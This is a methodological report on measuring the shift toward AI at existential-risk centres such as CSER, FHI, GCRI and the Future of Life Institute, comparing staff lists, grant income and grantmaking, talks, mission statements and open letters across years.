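Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy lists CSER's members on its web page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. The list had 19 names in July 2024 and 18 in August 2026.

| Type of post | July 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research posts | 10 | 10 |
| Directors and managers | 4 | 3 |
| Affiliates | 3 | 3 |
| Visitors | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **19** | **18** |
| Clearly on AI | 1 | 2 |

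John Burden is an AI researcher on both lists. CSER recruited him in 2020 for a project on types of artificial general intelligence and their risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh holds the second AI post in 2026. His title changed from executive director of CSER to affiliate and director of the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme.

One person's change of role raises AI's share of the names from 5 to 11 per cent. Without affiliates and visitors, the share hardly changes, from one in 14 to one in 13. Over the same period, Charlotte Hammer went from affiliate to assistant professor of global risk and resilience, specialising in health security. The two changes with a clear subject are split between AI and pandemics.

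These shares are minimums. In 2026, only three members have titles that name a subject, which is AI for Ó hÉigeartaigh, health security for Hammer and food security for Asaf Tzachor. With Burden, a coder could classify four people without further reading. The AI share would be 11 per cent if none of the other 14 worked mainly on AI and 89 per cent if all of them did. Both extremes are unrealistic, but narrowing the range would require a biography or a few recent papers for each person.

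The list also needs checking against CSER's own team page, because CSaP evidently doesn't update it promptly. The August 2026 version omits S. M. Amadae, who became director in 2025, and may include people who have left.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme spans CSER and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which works only on AI. Counting him in full at CSER gives 2 AI posts out of 18, or 11 per cent. Counting him as half a post gives 1.5 out of 17.5, or 9 per cent, and counting him only at the Leverhulme Centre gives 1 out of 17, or 6 per cent. The differences would be larger if several people held joint posts, and at Cambridge nearly all of them would be AI researchers because of the Leverhulme Centre's focus.

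The Leverhulme Centre opened a year after CSER's first postdoctoral staff arrived. From then on, Cambridge could place AI researchers there instead of at CSER. A modest share of AI staff at CSER could therefore reflect how the university divides its posts, even if CSER's leaders cared a great deal about AI.

### GCRI and FLI

GCRI's staff peaked at five people in 2021–2022 and had fallen to Seth Baum alone by the end of 2024, according to GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). Each person made up 20% of the staff at its peak. A share of staff is meaningless for one person, so only how Baum spends his time can be measured after the others left.

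GCRI had three fellows in 2024, unpaid or part-time, whom other centres might list as staff. They worked on peace in East Asia, insurance and undergraduate teaching, and the study of catastrophic risk in Africa. None worked mainly on AI.

Baum's explanation for the decline is that funders and colleagues were more interested in work on particular risks than in GCRI's work across all of them, though he takes full responsibility for the institute's size and admits that it could have done much differently. If he is right, posts in cross-cutting research disappeared partly because the field had split into specialisms, including AI.

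The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grew while GCRI and FHI shrank. Blumble's *Future of Life Institute*, a copy of a November 2024 job advertisement, describes a team of 20 that had grown from a small part-time group within a couple of years. In July 2026, FLI's *Our people* listed 38 staff. FLI's *Past volunteers* lists 11 people whom a count of employees would miss.

| Programme | Staff, July 2026 | AI in the job title |
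|---|---|---|
| Policy | 20 | 5 |
| Futures | 4 | 0 |
| Communications | 6 | 0 |
| Operations and grants | 7 | 0 |
| President | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **38** | **5** |

The five include the head of work on "compute", the computing power that companies need to train AI systems. AI's share is 13 per cent by title alone. That is certainly too low, because many other titles describe an audience or a place, such as "U.S. Faith Liaison" or "UK Policy lead". If the whole policy team works on AI, the share is 53 per cent, or 67 per cent excluding the operations and grants staff and the president.

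The higher figures are closer to the truth. No job title mentions nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes the policy team's work as shaping rules for AI in Europe and the United States. The exact share is still uncertain, because another copy of the institute's staff page lists 40 people, 23 of them in policy, which would raise the middle figure from 53 to 58 per cent. Two of the additional policy staff are fellows.

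These figures are hard to compare with an earlier year's because the programmes changed. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute divided its work into policy, outreach and grantmaking. By 2023 it also had a Futures programme, whose projects included a film about AI in nuclear escalation. The institute says its annual reports cover its team as well as its work, so a coder could extend the table back to 2022. Before then there were too few paid staff for a share to be informative.

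One earlier post shows why job titles are not enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Tucker Davey*, an undated staff biography, describes his work as AI messaging and nuclear safety, so divided credit would give half of his post to each. No title on the July 2026 list mentions nuclear weapons, though the person in charge of military AI may well deal with them.

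## Grants received and grants made

Funders often decide what a small centre can afford to work on, so a change in its income can help explain a change in its papers or staff. FHI, GCRI and CSER depend on grants from others, whereas the Future of Life Institute (FLI) raises money and gives much of it away. Income and grants made need to be counted separately because FLI gave money to researchers at FHI and GCRI in 2015, and adding its grants to their income would count the same dollars twice.

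### Earmarked and unrestricted money

An earmarked grant pays only for a stated subject, such as research on AI safety, so it is easy to classify from the funder's description. A centre can spend an unrestricted grant, which funders often call "general support", however it chooses. A coder has to divide that money among subjects after it is spent, for example in proportion to the number of the centre's researchers working on each subject.

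Even grants earmarked for AI can give a misleading picture of how much a centre spends on it. For example, a centre might have £300,000 of unrestricted money and spend £100,000 of it on AI. If a donor then adds £100,000 for AI alone, the centre can use the gift for the AI work it was already doing and move its own £100,000 to pandemics. The share of its income earmarked for AI rises from zero to 25 per cent, but the share of its spending that goes to AI falls from 33 to 25 per cent.

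Large grants can distort AI's yearly share of a centre's income because they arrive all at once but pay for years of work. Suppose a centre receives £500,000 a year, a fifth of it for AI, and then wins £4 million for five years of AI research. If the whole grant is counted in the year it arrives, AI's share of income rises to 91 per cent, then drops back to 20 per cent the next year. If the grant is spread over the five years, the share is 69 per cent each year. The second method is closer to what the staff are doing, but it requires knowing how fast the centre spent the money, and few centres publish that.

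### FHI's income

According to Sandberg, the Oxford Martin School provided 60 per cent of FHI's funding in 2005–2016, the insurer Amlin 20 per cent and private donors 20 per cent.

| Source | Amount | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, 2006–2012 | £1.3m | None in particular |
| Oxford Martin School, 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Long-range technological change |
| One private donor, alongside the 2012–2014 grant | £225,000 | The same |
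| Amlin, 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals, before 2016 | £760,000 | Mostly unknown |
| FLI, 2015 | $1.8m | AI safety |
| European Research Council | €2m | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | £1.6m | General support |
| Open Philanthropy, 2018 | £13.3m | Unrestricted, by Sandberg's account |

The first five rows add up to between £4.2 million and £4.4 million, depending on whether the £760,000 includes the £225,000. Either way, they roughly match Sandberg's percentages. His split covers three main funders rather than all of FHI's income, because it adds up to 100 per cent without the European money behind FHI's early work on human enhancement or the 2015 FLI grant.

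Neither the Martin School nor Amlin named AI as the subject of its funding. Some private donors may have done so, since Sandberg mentions an Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety that started before 2016 and sounds like a donor's gift. If all the private donations were for AI, AI's share of the £4.2–4.4 million would be about a fifth. Counting the programme on technological change would raise it to about half, but that is a generous estimate because the programme's brief covered any technology that might transform society.

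These figures are a poor guide to what FHI was studying. AI was one of its main research topics from 2011, when almost none of its income was labelled as AI funding. Its researchers worked on AI with money that let them choose their topics, unlike the academic grants that had shaped much of FHI's early output.

The FLI grant of 2015 is the first large sum in Sandberg's account that was certainly for AI. The European grant, which he doesn't date, was slightly larger. It paid for research on how to make decisions when nobody can sensibly estimate the odds of the outcomes, and aimed to improve on the precautionary principle (roughly, the rule of avoiding actions that might cause serious harm, even if the harm is unproven). That research bears on AI and on much else, so the main-topic rule doesn't count it as AI. Under that rule, AI's share of the two grants is a little under half.

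Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant of £13.3 million to FHI was about three times the total of the first five rows. At the time it was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later froze hiring altogether, so much of the money was never spent. Counting the full grant as FHI's research effort, for 2018 or for any run of years, would greatly overstate the work done.

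### What funders call general support

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, sorts its grants under headings, but using them to classify unrestricted grants gives inconsistent results.

The web address that Sandberg cites for the £1.6 million grant of 2017 ends in "general support" but is in a section on potential risks from advanced AI, so the funder filed an unrestricted grant under AI risk. In the same year Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000, also as general support, but filed it under "Global Catastrophic Risks". It did the same with further grants to FLI of $250,000 in 2018, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020.

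These headings put FHI under AI and FLI under a broader category in 2017, but the centres' records suggest nearly the reverse. Around this time FHI was setting up a biosafety team and a programme for young researchers in any field, while both of the research programmes FLI had funded by 2018 were entirely about AI. A heading probably shows which part of the funder's budget paid for the grant. That is useful evidence of why the funder gave the money, but it doesn't commit the centre to working on that subject.

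The choice of label makes an enormous difference to FHI's figures. Sandberg's source for the 2018 grant is FHI's own announcement, so the heading of the 2017 grant can't simply be carried over to it. Of the £14.9 million in the two grants, AI accounts for:

- nothing, if general support has no subject
- 11 per cent, if only the 2017 grant counts as AI
- 100 per cent, if the 2018 grant counts too

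Headings also change when a funder reorganises. Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records, lists Open Philanthropy's 2015 grant to FLI for AI research under "Navigating Transformative AI", with Coefficient Giving as the funder. A comparison of a funder's grants over a decade needs one set of headings throughout, or the change of name may look like a change of priorities.

When a centre's money is unrestricted, the subjects its staff work on are a better guide to its use than the grant's label. For FHI, this would mean spreading the Open Philanthropy money over the years when the institute spent it, then dividing each year's amount among subjects in proportion to that year's research posts. AI's share of the money would then be close to its share of staff, so unrestricted grants add little independent evidence about what FHI worked on.

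### GCRI and its funders

GCRI is small enough for single donors to matter a great deal. Its budget was around $140,000 in 2018. GCRI put its annual budget at about $400,000 at the end of 2021 and about $350,000 at the end of 2022.

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish foundation concerned with worldwide risks, paid for GCRI's work on two long papers about the probability and effects of nuclear war. GCRI published them in 2018, but its staff had written most of the text earlier. Gordon Irlam funded GCRI's research on AI. Baum wrote that GCRI's research in 2021 had concentrated on AI "thanks to funding from Gordon Irlam", and he used almost the same words about 2022.

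Neither donor's amounts appear in GCRI's annual reports, so AI's share of its income can't be calculated. The reports do give a rough timeline of Irlam's support:

- by the start of 2021, it was paying for Tony Barrett to advise the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on a framework for managing AI risks
- during 2021, it paid for AI research projects, some of them with outside collaborators
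- late in 2021, it paid for projects that were still under way at the end of 2022

The budget rose at the same time, and GCRI used the extra money to hire the ethicist Andrea Owe. Her three 2021 publications were all on AI and the natural world. By 2022 she had also published on the ethics of space expansion, although Irlam was still funding AI research. Salaried researchers rarely work on only one subject, even when a donor has paid for it.

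Some of the AI money also went to other organisations because the work succeeded. After his first work on the US framework, Barrett won more funding and continued as a fellow at a Berkeley research centre and an analyst at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research. GCRI still supported the project in 2022, but he was leading it from those posts. GCRI's accounts would therefore understate how much AI work its first grant led to.

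Baum complained in 2018 that much of the money for work on catastrophic risk went only to larger organisations. Groups needed large grants to grow but had to be large already to win them. Until then, almost all of GCRI's funding had been for research, although Baum wanted a more even split between research and outreach. The balance between subjects and between kinds of work depended on what a few donors would fund.

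### CSER's support

CSER is part of the University of Cambridge and files no accounts of its own, so a table of its grants by subject would need the university's records and funders' lists. The clearest recent item comes from the Future of Life Institute, which reports that its support enabled CSER to pay for a full five-year post for its next director, Matthew Connelly, who was due to start in July 2023.

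The FLI grant paid for the leadership of CSER, a centre that covers every existential risk. The grant is therefore cross-cutting and counts as zero for AI under the main-topic rule. FLI was well known for its AI campaigns by the summer of 2023, but counting the grant as AI money on the basis of FLI's reputation would make CSER look more focused on AI than its own work justified. S. M. Amadae took over as director in 2025, well before the five years were up.

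The largest AI grant in Cambridge during CSER's lifetime was £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, which created a separate centre at the university in 2016. CSER's staff had helped to win the grant, and Sandberg counts the new centre among the AI projects related to FHI. Three centres could therefore plausibly mention the £10 million in their histories, and adding up their figures without checking for overlap would count it three times.

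Two grants are too few to show whether CSER's funders moved towards AI after 2023. One of them went to a different centre, and the other funded a post with no specified subject.

### FLI's two large gifts

FLI's money came mostly from two donors. Shortly after the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial. According to *Future of Life Institute grant*, an account of the programme by the charity evaluator GiveWell, FLI planned to award $6 million of this in a first competition, to individual projects and new research centres. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and all of this money was for AI.

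The second gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a huge quantity of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. FLI's *Finances* calls the gift "unconditional" and Buterin FLI's largest donor by far. ProPublica, a news organisation that publishes the tax filings of US nonprofits, records FLI's income as about $482,000 in 2020 and $549.5 million in 2021.

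The Future of Life Institute's net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million during 2022, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. It lost $150.8 million on investments and gave $372.7 million in "grants to charitable organizations", compared with $9.9 million in such grants the following year.

Most of the 2022 grants were probably transfers to related bodies rather than FLI's usual awards. FLI had assets of only $6.3 million at the end of 2024, yet it spent $46.2 million in 2025. It did little fundraising that year and says that funds serving as an endowment covered the difference. Those funds must mostly have been outside FLI's balance sheet. Kindora, a company that sells data on grants, also notes major awards from FLI to set up related organisations. One of these was presumably the Future of Life Foundation, which took in $25.0 million in 2022 according to Cause IQ,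 another data company, equal to about 7 per cent of FLI's grants that year.

Including the transfers would make AI's share depend mostly on how a coder classified them. The $372.7 million is more than five times what FLI gave in all the other years for which there are figures. AI's share of everything FLI has given since 2015 would be at least 85 per cent if the transfers were classified as AI, but could not be much above 15 per cent if they weren't. Including them could also count money twice, because some of what FLI sent out in 2022 may have come back as income and gone out again as ordinary grants. It's better to leave 2022 out of the dollar totals and report it separately.

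### FLI's grants year by year

The Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* lists its grant programmes and, for most of them, the number of grants. The table places each programme in the year named in its title or, if the title names no year, the year FLI launched it. The dollar figures for 2015 and 2018 are amounts awarded, and the later ones are FLI's recorded spending on grants.

| Year | Grants on FLI's lists | Mainly on AI | AI share by number | Dollars | AI share by dollars |
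|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 34 | 34 | 100% | $6.5m | 100% |
| 2018 | 10 | 10 | 100% | $2m | 100% |
| 2021 | 3 | 0–3 | Unknown | $12.2m–$13.9m | Unknown |
| 2022 | 15 | 0–5 | 0–33% | $372.7m | Not meaningful |
| 2023 | 16 | 0–16 | Unknown | $9.9m | Unknown |
| 2024 | 35 | 33 or 34 | 94% or 97% | About $8.3m | 30–81% of the $6.3m with named recipients |
| 2025 | 8 | 7 | 88% | $26.7m | Unknown |

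The first two grant rounds run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), in 2015 and 2018, were wholly about AI. FLI ran no grant programme in 2016, 2017, 2019 or 2020. Wikipedia's archived article on FLI gives totals of $6.5 million for the 2015 round and $2 million for the 2018 round. It counts 37 recipients in 2015, while FLI lists 34 grants. FLI's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* describes the 2018 round as its second programme focused on AI safety. One project in that round was about getting AI agents to cooperate with others they had never worked with before.

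FLI didn't pay out all of its 2015 awards that year. It spent only $1.7 million in total in 2015, and $6.4 million over the three years to 2017, slightly less than the awards alone. Researchers must have received some of the money later or through another organisation. Counting grants when they were paid rather than when they were awarded would spread the first round over several years instead of putting it all in 2015.

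The table gives a range for 2021 because the sources are indirect. Intellispect, a website that summarises tax filings, reports 12 grants worth $13.9 million from 2019 to 2021. FLI spent $1.7 million in total in 2019 and 2020, so even if all of that was grants, it granted at least $12.2 million in 2021.

In June 2021, FLI announced a $25 million programme "for existential risk reduction", funded by Buterin. Despite the broad title, the fellowships that FLI has offered since 2021 are in technical AI safety, for PhD students and recent PhD graduates. In 2024 it added PhD fellowships on how the United States and China govern AI. None of these fellows appear in the table, and including them would raise AI's share from 2021 onwards.

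Nuclear-war research is the largest non-AI area of FLI's giving. FLI opened the programme in September 2022 with $3 million and made ten grants, which are in the 2022 row. The other 24 grants of 2021–2023 were made under programmes named only by year, so the table gives their AI count as a range from 0 to 24. The true figure is below 24, because the support for CSER's director falls in this period.

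AI's share of FLI's grants, by number, was 100 per cent in the two rounds before Buterin's gift and between 52 and 84 per cent in 2021–2025. If the centres had turned to AI, the share should have risen instead. FLI began by funding AI work and added broader subjects once it had money that no donor had assigned to AI. The share then rose from at most a third of grants in 2022 to nearly all of them in 2024 and 2025. However, ten of the 15 grants in 2022 came from a single call for proposals, which accounts for most of that year's low share.

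In 2024, 16 of the 35 grants came from a programme on using AI to solve problems such as poverty and disease. The Future of Life Institute (2024) gave their total as $240,000, an average of $15,000 each. They are plainly about AI, but not about AI as a threat to humanity. Another 13 grants were for research on how AI could concentrate power in a few hands. The remaining six are institutional grants, which the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* describes:

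- a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy
- an association for safe and ethical AI
- grants for journalists who investigate the harms of AI
- an economist's research on the effects of advanced AI
- the Federation of American Scientists, for a project on AI and other global risks
- The Elders, a group of senior statesmen and stateswomen founded by Nelson Mandela, for a project on long-term leadership

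Four grants are mainly about AI, and a fifth covers AI along with other dangers. The description of the grant to The Elders doesn't mention AI.

Seven of the eight grants described in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *2025 Grants* are explicitly about AI, and the eighth is for a programme to develop hopeful visions of the future. The eight are only a selection. FLI's *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025) records a grant of $242,981 that is not among them, and FLI says it made many of the year's grants through open competitions. The share for 2025 as a whole could therefore be higher or lower. FLI put up its page of 2025 grants in July 2026, according to its *Archives*, so a list for 2026 probably won't exist until 2027.

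### Number and dollars in 2024

At least 94 per cent of the grants FLI made in 2024 were for AI work, but AI's share of the money was probably much lower. Grantable, a website for people seeking grants, reproduces the recipients and purposes listed in FLI's tax filing for that year.

| Purpose in the filing | Grants | Dollars | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4 | $1.90m | 30% |
| AI together with other global risks | 1 | $0.75m | 12% |
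| Other subjects | 5 | $1.15m | 18% |
| Several purposes in one payment | 1 | $2.47m | 39% |
| **All 12 grants** | **12** | **$6.3m** | |

The twelfth grant, for $15,000 or less, is too small to make a difference. The association for safe and ethical AI received $1.5 million, almost 80 per cent of the money for AI alone. The five grants for other subjects include $620,000 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war and $169,000 for Wise Ancestors, a conservation project that FLI had helped to launch. The other three were for a course on imagining future worlds, research into global institutions, and solutions to problems of collective action. A coder who knows those projects well might classify one or two of them as AI.

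The largest payment is the hardest to classify. FLI gave $2.47 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passed it on to Encode (the youth campaign), the journalism grants, The Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project and more university research on nuclear war. The filing doesn't list how much went to each of these five purposes. If none of this payment or the joint project counts as AI spending, AI's share of the dollars is 30 per cent. If all of both counts, the share is 81 per cent, which is too high because part of the money was for nuclear-war research. AI's share is 52 per cent if the five purposes received equal amounts, only Encode and the journalism grants count as AI, and half of the joint project does.

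The filing also leaves money out. The Future of Life Institute reports spending about $17 million in 2024, 49 per cent of it ($8.3 million) on grants. That is $2 million more than the total of the 12 grants. US nonprofits report grants to foreign bodies on a separate form, so some of the gap may be payments to universities abroad, including AI fellowships. If the whole $2 million went to AI, the lowest possible AI share would rise from 30 to 47 per cent.

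Counting grants gives more weight to programmes that make many small grants, which in 2024 were all about AI, while counting dollars gives more weight to the few large institutional grants. Dollars are usually the better measure of how a funder divides its effort, but outsiders can learn more about FLI from the number of grants, because the institute publishes the purposes of its grants more often than the amounts.

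### The project with the Federation of American Scientists

FLI's $1.5 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists is the clearest case of funding for work that combines AI with other risks. The federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) describes an 18-month study of how AI affects nuclear weapons, biological engineering, autonomous weapons and cyber security. The federation organised workshops and wrote the reports. FLI paid $750,000, half of the total, in 2024.

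How much of the $1.5 million counts as AI money depends on the rule:

| Rule | AI money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic, applied to the six workshop memos | $250,000 | 17% |
| Equal division among the five subjects named in the grant | $300,000 | 20% |
| Divided credit, with half of each joint memo to AI | $875,000 | 58% |
| Main topic, applied to the grant as a whole | $1.5m | 100% |
| Any mention | $1.5m | 100% |

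The main-topic rule gives opposite results for the memos and for the grant as a whole. Only one of the six memos is mainly about AI, but the grant's stated purpose is to investigate "the implications of artificial intelligence on global risk", so a coder would reasonably call it an AI grant. The sensible unit is whatever the funder decided on, and FLI decided on one grant. Coding it that way leaves the project's nuclear and biological work out of the record.

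The any-mention rule has the opposite fault, because it counts the full $1.5 million grant under each of AI, nuclear weapons, biology, autonomous weapons and cyber security, for a total of $7.5 million. FLI's spending on nuclear risk would appear to rise by half, from the $3 million research programme to $4.5 million. That overstates the increase, although two of the memos did deal with nuclear matters.

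The table of 2024 spending avoids both faults by giving joint subjects a separate column, which shows that FLI was paying security experts to study AI while it continued to fund ordinary research on nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) ended the project in May 2026 with a final report and an event in Washington, where it called FLI "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank".

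### Whether the money came first

When a centre's research focus and its funding change together, the funder may have caused the shift or chosen a centre that was already shifting. Centres also write their proposals with funders in mind. The order of events helps a little in telling which happened, and the four centres differ.

FHI's interest in AI came before the money for it. Its pivot to AI began in January 2011, four years before its first large grant that was certainly for AI. Sandberg writes that FHI's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*, so the money was more a result of the AI work than its cause. The main doubt concerns the Martin School's second round, which FHI secured in 2011 for research on future technologies. It was broad enough to pay for AI research and arrived in the year of the pivot, so it may have helped FHI act on an interest it already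 had. Open Philanthropy's grants came six or seven years after the pivot, so they could explain why the AI governance team grew so large, but not why FHI took up AI.

GCRI provides the strongest evidence that funders led the choice of subject. Its publications on AI rose sharply in 2017, two years after it won a grant in FLI's first round. Its most detailed work on nuclear war followed money from the Global Challenges Foundation. In 2021, when all of its publications were about AI, Baum credited Irlam by name. As director, Baum had reason to thank a donor generously, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the money had determined GCRI's subject.

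Still, Irlam didn't introduce GCRI to AI. By GCRI's account, Baum's main project at the end of 2018 was already the survey of general-intelligence projects that he later listed among the 2021 publications. In his 2021 report, Baum says the year's work broadly followed a plan he had published twelve months earlier, and that the details depended partly on which projects got funding. Funding seems to have determined which of its many interests GCRI could pursue. This also fits 2022, when Irlam's funding continued but Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Baum to write and speak about nuclear war.

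FLI was already working on AI when Musk, its first big donor, announced his donation after the institute's Puerto Rico conference on the subject. He restricted the money to AI, and all of FLI's grants were about AI for as long as his programme lasted. FLI now refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Musk's SpaceXAI, so its current focus on AI is unlikely to be a service to AI companies that fund it.

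Buterin's gift is the most useful test of how a centre spends undirected money, because it came with no conditions and he has no role in FLI's decisions. FLI used some of the money for nuclear war, biodiversity and CSER, but most of it, judging by the grants it describes, for AI. Buterin dislikes the result. *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news post by the cryptocurrency exchange BingX, reports him as saying that FLI moved from a wide agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. He had expected the institute to raise between $10 million and $25 million from his tokens, but it raised around $500 million.

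He is not a neutral witness, because he also disagrees with FLI about which safeguards would work. His account of the grants is only half right. FLI's research money went entirely to AI before he gave it anything, so its wide agenda was mainly visible in its other work. But he is right that the kind of AI work changed. The 2015 and 2018 rounds funded researchers. At least four of the eight grants that FLI describes for 2025 are mainly meant to reach the public or particular communities: an investigative media project, online videos, a religious initiative in Utah and a campaign for "pro-family" AI. Classifying grants only by whether they are about AI would put these in the same category as a computer scientist's research on cooperating machines.

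## Public communications and mission statements

Several of FLI's grants in 2025 paid for work meant to reach the public. The centres also address the public directly, through open letters, talks, newsletters, podcasts and the mission statements on their websites. This material is easy to miscount, and it probably explains much of the impression that the centres turned to AI, since most outsiders know a centre mainly through it.

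### What counts as one communication

Some formats reach far more people than others. Suppose a centre publishes a hundred news posts in a year, ten of them on AI, and each post has 500 readers. It also releases one open letter on AI, which a million people read about in the press. AI then accounts for 11 per cent of the items (11 of 101) but 96 per cent of the readers.

Nobody publishes reader numbers for most of this material, and signatures are a poor substitute because they depend on how long a letter has been open and whom the organisers asked. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its statement on superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). FLI announced more than 65,000 signatures in its newsletter of 1 November, and the total on its *Our content*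 had reached 134,015 by November 2026. A fair comparison would use letters that had been open for the same length of time.

The Decoder judged in *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* that FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause made headlines but had no impact on the industry's pace.

A coder can classify a newsletter as a whole or item by item, and the two methods can give different results. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI March, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) opens with nuclear weapons, so a coder who goes by the lead item would classify the whole newsletter as nuclear. But five of its nine items (56 per cent) are mainly about AI.

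Social media posts are the hardest communications to count. A thread of ten posts could be one communication or ten, and centres rarely keep a list. In 2022 GCRI used social media to publish a series of analyses of the war in Ukraine, but its annual report doesn't give the number. It's safer to leave social media out of the totals than to guess.

Dates need checking too. FLI's website dates its letter on research priorities to 28 October 2015, but Galef (2015) announced it in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January. The newsletters for March, April, May and June 2020 are all dated 15 July 2020. The page for the superintelligence statement is dated a month before the statement's release.

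### Mission statements

FHI's stated goals never mentioned AI. Sandberg quotes eight wordings from the institute's website, dated from October 2005 to 2020, and two from internal discussions in 2011 and 2014. The first two website versions promised to study "anticipated technological developments". In October 2008, before its research turned towards AI in 2011, FHI removed the reference to technology and wrote only of "big picture questions for humanity". The later versions are just as general.

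None of the ten wordings names AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, so there is nothing to compare AI with, and scoring its share as zero would be wrong. FHI also lost the ability to update its website in 2022, so its mission page couldn't have shown a second shift after that.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a London charity that tries to prevent futures with astronomical amounts of suffering. In its *Annual report and financial statements* for 2024, the trustees write that most of its research effort goes into keeping AI systems out of catastrophic conflict with one another. They attribute this focus to what they "currently believe" about where the worst risks lie. Even the charity's formal objectives mention AI, as an example of an emerging technology.

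Yet none of the five research titles that the trustees give as examples mentions AI. One is *Winning Isn't Enough* and another is *Should we Expect the Future to be Good?* Two more concern "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave none of them worse off. Coding by these titles would put the AI share at zero, while coding by the statement of aims would put it above half. At FHI the errors would be reversed, since a fair number of its titles name AI but its mission never did.

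CSER has presented its work under the same four headings, one of them AI, since at least 2020. This shows that CSER still wants outsiders to see it as a broad centre. It doesn't show whether the balance of the work has changed, because AI would be one of the four headings however much of the work it took up.

FLI has described itself in several ways, and some of the descriptions were in use at the same time.

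| When | Where | Subjects named |
|---|---|---|
| Early, undated | Mission text | Nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, strong AI |
| End of 2016 | Message to supporters | AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology |
| April 2026 | Podcast description | AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons, climate change |
| May 2026 | Press release | AI |
| 2026 | Mission page | Advanced AI, militarised AI, nuclear war, "pro-social platforms" |
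| December 2026 | Newsletter | None |

The early text survives in a Live Forever Club repost, *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. At the end of 2016, the Future of Life Institute told supporters that it looked "especially closely" at its four risks and was equally interested in hopeful futures. Its podcast description still lists the same four risks, probably because nobody has revised it. In its newsletter, the institute promises only to steer "transformative technology" away from extreme risks.

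The press release is the clearest sign of change. It describes FLI as the world's oldest AI think tank, a claim that the Federation of American Scientists reproduced. The claim holds only if FLI has been an AI body since 2014, but FLI did not describe itself that way in 2016. The new wording can also mislead anyone coding old pages, because it appears in a standard box at the foot of Galef's January 2015 post. A careless coder, or a language model given only the page's text, would take it for FLI's self-description in its first year.

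Mission statements show how a centre wants outsiders to see it, but they are nearly useless for measuring how much of its output goes to AI. FLI's case also shows that a coder needs to compare the same page over time, because comparing a 2016 mission page with a 2026 press release would exaggerate the change.

### GCRI's talks

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's annual reports list the title, speaker and host of every talk. GCRI gave eight talks in 2021 and reported 13 for 2022.

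| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly on AI | *The ethics of sustainability for artificial intelligence*; *AI governance and global catastrophic risk*; *Setting the stage for future AI governance* (given twice); *Risk analysis and artificial general intelligence* | *Nonhuman-compatible AI*; *Deepening AI ethics*; *Limits of the value alignment paradigm* |
| Doubtful | None | *Digitalisation and sustainability transitions* |
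| Other talks | 3 | 9 |
| **All talks** | **8** | **13** |
| **AI share** | **63%** | **23% or 31%** |

A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" would miss the talk on AI alignment, because its title has only "value alignment", and would lower the 2022 share to 15 per cent. Counting the repeated 2021 talk once would lower that year's share to 57 per cent.

Two of the 13 talks listed for 2022 probably belong to 2021. The list runs backwards from December to February and then ends with two talks dated December, which must have taken place after the 2021 report came out. Neither is about AI. Moving them to 2021 makes AI's share of talks 50 per cent in 2021 and 27 or 36 per cent in 2022, so the share still falls, but by less.

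AI's share of GCRI's papers fell much further between these years, from all nine to none or one of nine. The talks are better evidence of timing, because a speaker can change subject in weeks. In 2022 GCRI's staff gave three talks before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. Two were about AI and the third was the doubtful case on digitalisation. Of the eight talks after the invasion, one was about AI. The others included one on the risk of nuclear war in Ukraine and several general introductions to catastrophic risk.

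A talk's host also influences its subject. Three of the five AI talks in 2021 were for bodies devoted to AI: a Berkeley research centre, a conference on sustainable AI and a Japanese society's group on general intelligence. NASA's planetary defence office hosted the 2022 talk on asteroids. A list of talks partly reflects who invites a centre to speak, and GCRI's list is too short for this effect to average out. However, the choice of hosts can't account for how abruptly the subjects changed in February 2022.

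### FLI's open letters

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* collects the institute's letters up to 2024, and the institute's main content page has the two since then. The table lists each letter under its year of release. It leaves out lists of signatories and a 2018 statement that supporters of an existing letter read to the United Nations. Pages from June 2015 and January 2016 seem to concern the same economists' letter, so the table includes it once.

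| Year | Letter or statement | Subject | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Research priorities for beneficial AI | AI | 11,251 |
| 2015 | Researchers against autonomous weapons | AI weapons | 34,378 |
| 2015 | Economists on AI and the digital economy | AI | Not shown |
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | AI | 5,720 |
| 2017 | Companies to the UN on autonomous weapons | AI weapons | 110 |
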